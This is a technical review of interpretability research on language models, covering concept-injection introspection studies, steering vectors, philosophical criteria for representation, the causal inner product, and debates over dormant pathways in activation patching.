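In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to give the token's label or answer "none", so "yes" was not a possible answer. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are for the concepts that did best in a preliminary round.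 Accuracy with random vectors of the same length was below chance.

Attention heads were essential here. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. The researchers replaced the outputs of the 32 heads with their outputs from an injection at one position, and those of the later heads with their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the later heads in 38 to 40% of trials and the other position in 3 to 5%. The later heads attend to the token just after the altered one, and redirecting their attention often changed the answer.

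This task requires the model to find the altered position, but not to identify the concept. An attention head could do well on it by attending to wherever the activations look unusual and copying the label.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Vector present during the answer | Reports with injection | Reports without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | About 20%, with the right name | 0 of 100 |
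| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Yes | Up to 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Up to 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Yes | About 39% | 0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, with an image | Yes | 44.7% | 3 of 972 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | No | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | No | 39.9% | 0.8% |

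The two studies of Gemma 3 27B agree well, and both injected at layer 37. Elsewhere, attention matters in one study and hardly at all in another, probably because the injections were timed differently. Macar and colleagues kept adding the vector at the position where the answer begins, so the MLPs there could respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues added it only at an earlier token, so it could affect the answer only through attention.

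The general shift towards "yes" may depend on model size. Hahami and colleagues found it in a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found the opposite on unrelated questions in models with 235 and 405 billion. Both studies used relative scores for "yes" and "no", so the difference can't come from one counting answers and the other measuring logits. But Lederman and Mahowald measured these scores in the middle layers, while Hahami and colleagues measured them at the output, so the two results aren't fully comparable.

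The prompt can matter as much as the model. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got only 55% accuracy from the same model with their plain prompt. When they added a document to the prompt, accuracy rose to between 79 and 94%, whatever the document's subject.

Results also differ on whether detecting an injected concept is correlated with naming it correctly. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve the choice of concept, with a correlation of 0.68. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found no significant correlation in two larger models, so the link may be specific to one model. The question format could also contribute, because a model choosing from a list of nine concepts cannot default to "apple".

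Training affects how readily a model reports an injection. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false positives disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the direction associated with refusal from the instruction-tuned Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore result more from training the model to deny internal states than from later layers failing to respond to the vector.

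## What these tests say about whether a model represents a concept

Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that a model represents a concept. They reason that if adding a vector for concept C changes what the model writes about C, then later computation uses the vector's direction as information about C, and the model represents C along that direction.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used steering to test whether LLaVA-Next, a language model that also accepts images, represents image classes as directions. To conclude that the model uses a direction to represent a concept, they write, "we need to prove that the directions have effects on model outputs". They built difference-of-means vectors for pairs of image classes. Adding one of these vectors at the image positions moved the model's descriptions towards the target class, and they concluded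 that single directions represent an image's class.

If a vector pushes output tokens directly, its effect on the output doesn't show that the model uses C. A vector that only raises the logit of "pizza" makes a model write about pizza even if no later layer computes anything from it. Rajaram and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem because they add their vectors at the image positions, where they have no direct effect on the answer. But later layers could still turn such a vector into a fixed push towards certain tokens. When the researchers steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which they interpret as sensitivity to the original image. A fixed push towards "pizza" could produce the same description, because the model still had information about the outdoor scene.

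### What a representation has to do

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal activation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for something that helps explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. On this account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for the task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

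Harding tests for information with a probe. If H is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and L is the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new inputs, then

information about the property ≥ H − L.

For a yes-or-no property that holds half the time, the entropy H is 1 bit, so predicting the property from the activations with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that they carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. Steering gives no evidence that the activations carry this information, because the researcher supplies the vector, so the evidence has to come from unsteered runs.

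To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers remove that information, leave information about other properties intact, and check whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using it. If the model instead switches to "was", the change doesn't involve number. By the same standard, an honesty vector should change whether answers match the facts, and using the word "honest" more often doesn't count as the expected effect.

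Harding tests for error by looking for a failure that correcting an activation would fix. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the cause is an activation that marks "waltzes" as a verb, changing that mark to "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence correctly.

Philosophers disagree about whether this last requirement is needed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Information in this sense cannot be false, so an account of representation needs something more to allow for error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure, so it leaves error out of its criteria.

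*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for a more specific case, an internal representation of whether a sentence is true. It should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. All four are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that predicted truth with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably learned something that coincided with truth in the original data.

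A direct push on output tokens could easily pass the test that Herrmann and Levinstein give as an example of evidence for use. In that test, Marks and Tegmark (2023) shifted activations along a candidate truth direction and measured the probabilities of "True" and "False" as answers. A vector that only raised the probability of "False" would also make a model worse at judging true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein's own illustration is a better test. A model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If an edit makes it treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should choose the newspaper, and a push on "False" would not produce that answer.

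The table matches each requirement to the evidence a steering study could provide. The first three rows follow Harding, and the last two come from Herrmann and Levinstein.

| Requirement | Evidence for it | Could a direction for a word pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about C | In unsteered runs, activations along v predict C on new kinds of text | Yes, if the word usually appears where C applies |
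| Use | Editing v changes answers that depend on C without naming it, and leaves other answers alone | Not if the right answers vary independently of the word |
| Capacity for error | Some mistakes come with a wrong value along v, and correcting the value repairs them | Only where the correct answer is the word itself |
| Coherence | The reading survives rewording and reverses under negation | Often not, since a negated sentence contains nearly the same words |
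| Uniformity | The same direction works across subjects | Yes, if the same word fits all of them |

Most of the tests in earlier sections examine whether a model uses a concept, but they support claims of different strength. Shih and colleagues distinguish three such claims. An edit that works at the final output shows a direct effect on the answer. An edit that works when later layers process it shows that later computation responds to it. To conclude that an edit changed a state the model computes with, a researcher must also vary the next operation and find that the result follows from the edited value. Their own edits to a puzzle's state meet this standard, but most steering results support only one of the two weaker claims.

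### The direction to add and the direction to read

A direction that represents a concept can directly promote the concept's words, so a vector that does this isn't necessarily a shortcut. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain why with a theory of concepts in a model's last layer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definitions.

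Let λ be the final stream for some context and γ(y) the unembedding row of token y, so that λ · γ(y) is the token's logit. A concept such as male–female corresponds to pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". The concept has an unembedding representation u if the difference between the two rows of every pair is a positive multiple of u. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then

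λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")),

which is a multiple of λ · u. So u separates the concept's words at the output and works as a probe for reading the concept from the stream.

Steering needs a direction a that a researcher can add to λ. Park, Choe and Veitch call this the embedding representation. It should make female words more likely relative to male ones without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French. If w is the word direction for French over English, this means

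a · u > 0 and a · w = 0.

Adding u to change gender may also change language, because u and w need not be perpendicular. Suppose u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), and the rows differ by exactly u in each gender pair and exactly w in each language pair. Adding u then raises the log-odds of the female word by 1 and those of the French word by 0.6. Adding a = (1, −0.75) raises the female word's log-odds by 1 and leaves the French word's unchanged.

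The causal inner product connects these two directions. It replaces the ordinary dot product of word directions with xᵀGy, where G is a matrix chosen so that independent concepts become perpendicular, uᵀGw = 0. The steering direction is then

a = Gu.

In the example, G has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), so Gu = (1, −0.75). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same idea as a change of coordinates that puts contexts and tokens in one space. The coordinates can be changed because the model's predictions depend only on the products λ · γ(y). Stretching the token vectors and shrinking the context vectors to match leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the angle between a steering vector and a word's row. A low cosine similarity between the two is therefore weak evidence that they are unrelated.

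Because a · u > 0, even an ideal steering direction in the last layer promotes the concept's words, so promoting them is not a sign of a shortcut. Removing u from a leaves (0, −0.75), which no longer affects the choice between male and female words but lowers the log-odds of French by 0.6. The projection test would therefore give the wrong result, since none of the intended effect survives even though a was the best possible direction for the concept.

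But the theory doesn't show that the model reasons with the concept. Adding the vector a in the last layer changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount in every context, so it is still a token push, though it affects a whole family of words. A vector added in an earlier layer passes through further computation, and its link to word directions may be much looser. Nadaf uses Park, Choe and Veitch's distinction to separate being able to read an answer from being able to steer towards it. Many function vectors from early layers steer well but decode to fragments, which is compatible with a theory about the last layer.

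Rajaram and colleagues also tried steering with the difference between the unembedding rows of two class names. These vectors worked no better than random ones when applied at the image positions. This suggests that later layers do not extract class names from raw word directions at those positions. It doesn't test the theory, which is about the last layer and calls for applying G to the difference first.

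The definitions also require a concept to have two opposite values that pairs of single tokens can express. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that they don't extend naturally to a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite. Honesty has an opposite, but honest and dishonest answers rarely differ by a fixed pair of words.

### Edits that use a dormant pathway

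Even if an edit affects later computation in a sensible way, it may do so through a pathway the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch along a direction, replacing only the part of an activation along that direction with its value from another prompt.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a small network that copies its input x. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

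Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input. Activations along this direction track the input, and patching along it controls the output, yet the network normally copies its input through the third value. For input 5, removing the direction changes the hidden values to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output falls to 0, which misleadingly suggests that the direction is necessary as well as sufficient.

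Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of the repeated name "John". They used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% on average. Replacing the MLP's whole activation did not reduce the lead at all, which suggests that this MLP doesn't normally carry the information. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. They consider the residual stream less prone to such misleading results.

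Steering can activate a dormant pathway even more easily than patching, because the steering vector doesn't have to include a part that varies with the input. Adding (0, 2, 0) to the hidden values of the copying network raises the output by 4 for every input. A vector trained to produce some behaviour could activate a dormant pathway in the same way. A difference of means is safer, because it has no component along directions where the two sets have the same average. For inputs 5 and 1 it is (4, 0, 4), so adding it leaves the second hidden value unchanged. At large strengths, it can still push activations outside their normal range.

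Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the idea that such directions are illusions. They argue that networks often spread information over many values, and that normal activations usually vary in some directions that the next step ignores. Finding that the next step ignores part of a direction is therefore no reason to dismiss that direction.

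They support this with the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal, splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching only the effective part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also classify the real pathway as an illusion.

This calculation leaves the effective part at its reduced length. Patching normally uses a direction vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expected this correction to strengthen their objection, but here it removes the discrepancy. Their broader point still holds, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 under the corrected test. Neither version of the test correctly separates the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the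 hidden coordinates makes the two directions swap roles.

The GPT-2 result therefore matters more. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time, and they see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a consistent shift of nearly half the lead is large for one component even if it rarely changes the answer. A dormant pathway is a plausible explanation for the contrast with replacing the whole MLP activation, which still needs explaining. But an effect this weak doesn't show that strong steering effects in the residual stream usually come from dormant pathways.

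A useful check on a steering vector is to compare it with a complete natural activation from a prompt that contains the concept. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested failed this check, so their success at steering is poor evidence that the model represents the task along those directions at those layers.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The claim that a model represents C along a particular direction also assumes that no other direction would do equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't establish this. Let J(x) be the table of slopes from the edited stream to the logits on prompt x, including all later layers. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then

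J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. If any such v₀ exists, infinitely many vectors are equivalent on that prompt.

The paper concludes more than its proof supports. The slopes depend on the prompt, so the same v₀ would have to satisfy the equation on every prompt, and the paper does not show that it does. The paper also estimates the number of ignored directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts. This measures which directions the activations usually occupy, but later layers could still respond strongly to the others.

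Their comparison of logits also counts against exact equivalence. They added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector and measured how far the logits moved. The logits moved 85 to 105% as far as they had under steering in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama-3.1-8B. These changes were smaller than those from replacing the steering vector with a random one, but far from zero. Classifiers for traits such as politeness may miss differences that are clear in the logits.

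Another experiment compared each difference-of-means vector with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the mean classifier scores of the steered texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions but gave similar scores. This could mean that very different vectors steer sentiment equally well, or that neither vector changed the scores much. Comparing the scores for each vector with those of the unsteered model would show which.

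There is better evidence for the weaker claim that quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour. The refusal vectors in *What Drives Representation Steering?* had low cosine similarities to one another but acted through mostly the same later components. This makes it hard to claim that any one of them is the model's refusal direction. The model could still have some internal state that leads to refusal and that several vectors can change.

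Whether two such vectors count as different representations depends on the claim being made. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two vectors differ only in a part that later layers ignore on every relevant prompt, it seems reasonable to say that they change the same content. Requiring the direction to vary with C in unsteered runs would narrow the choice further, but steering results alone can't show whether it does.

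### Representing the next word

A vector that directly promotes the token "harbour" might represent something narrower than the concept of a harbour: that the model is about to say "harbour". So far, this report has treated a direct token push only as evidence against the claim that a vector represents a concept.

Harding's requirements partly support this view. In unsteered runs, activity along the direction can predict when the model will write "harbour". Removing that activity should make the word less likely, as expected if the model uses the direction to choose its next word. Activity along a direction can also be wrong relative to the task of predicting text. After "The Colosseum is in", a high value along the direction for "Paris" would be an error, and lowering it would improve the prediction.

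However, the claim is almost trivial in the last layer, where every token has a direction that raises its logit. Llama 2 7B would then have 32,000 such representations because its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Saying that one of them represents the next word adds little to a description of how the logit is calculated.

Saying that a model represents an upcoming word explains more when that word affects something else. In the rhyming example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping in "light" as the planned rhyme also changed the word before it. The edited direction promoted "light", but the model also used that direction to prepare the rest of the line. "About to say 'light'" is a useful description of what the direction represents, but the model wasn't necessarily reasoning about light itself.

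A direct effect on output tokens limits what a researcher can claim a vector represents. If an honesty vector mainly promotes "honest", that is better evidence that it represents the word than that it represents whether an answer matches the facts. The same direction may still do both, since in the Jacobian-lens experiments the model's later steps relied most on the word-promoting part of a concept vector.

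A steering vector with no direct effect on the output tokens doesn't necessarily represent a richer concept. If later layers simply turn the backtracking vector into "wait", it represents little more than "about to say 'wait'".
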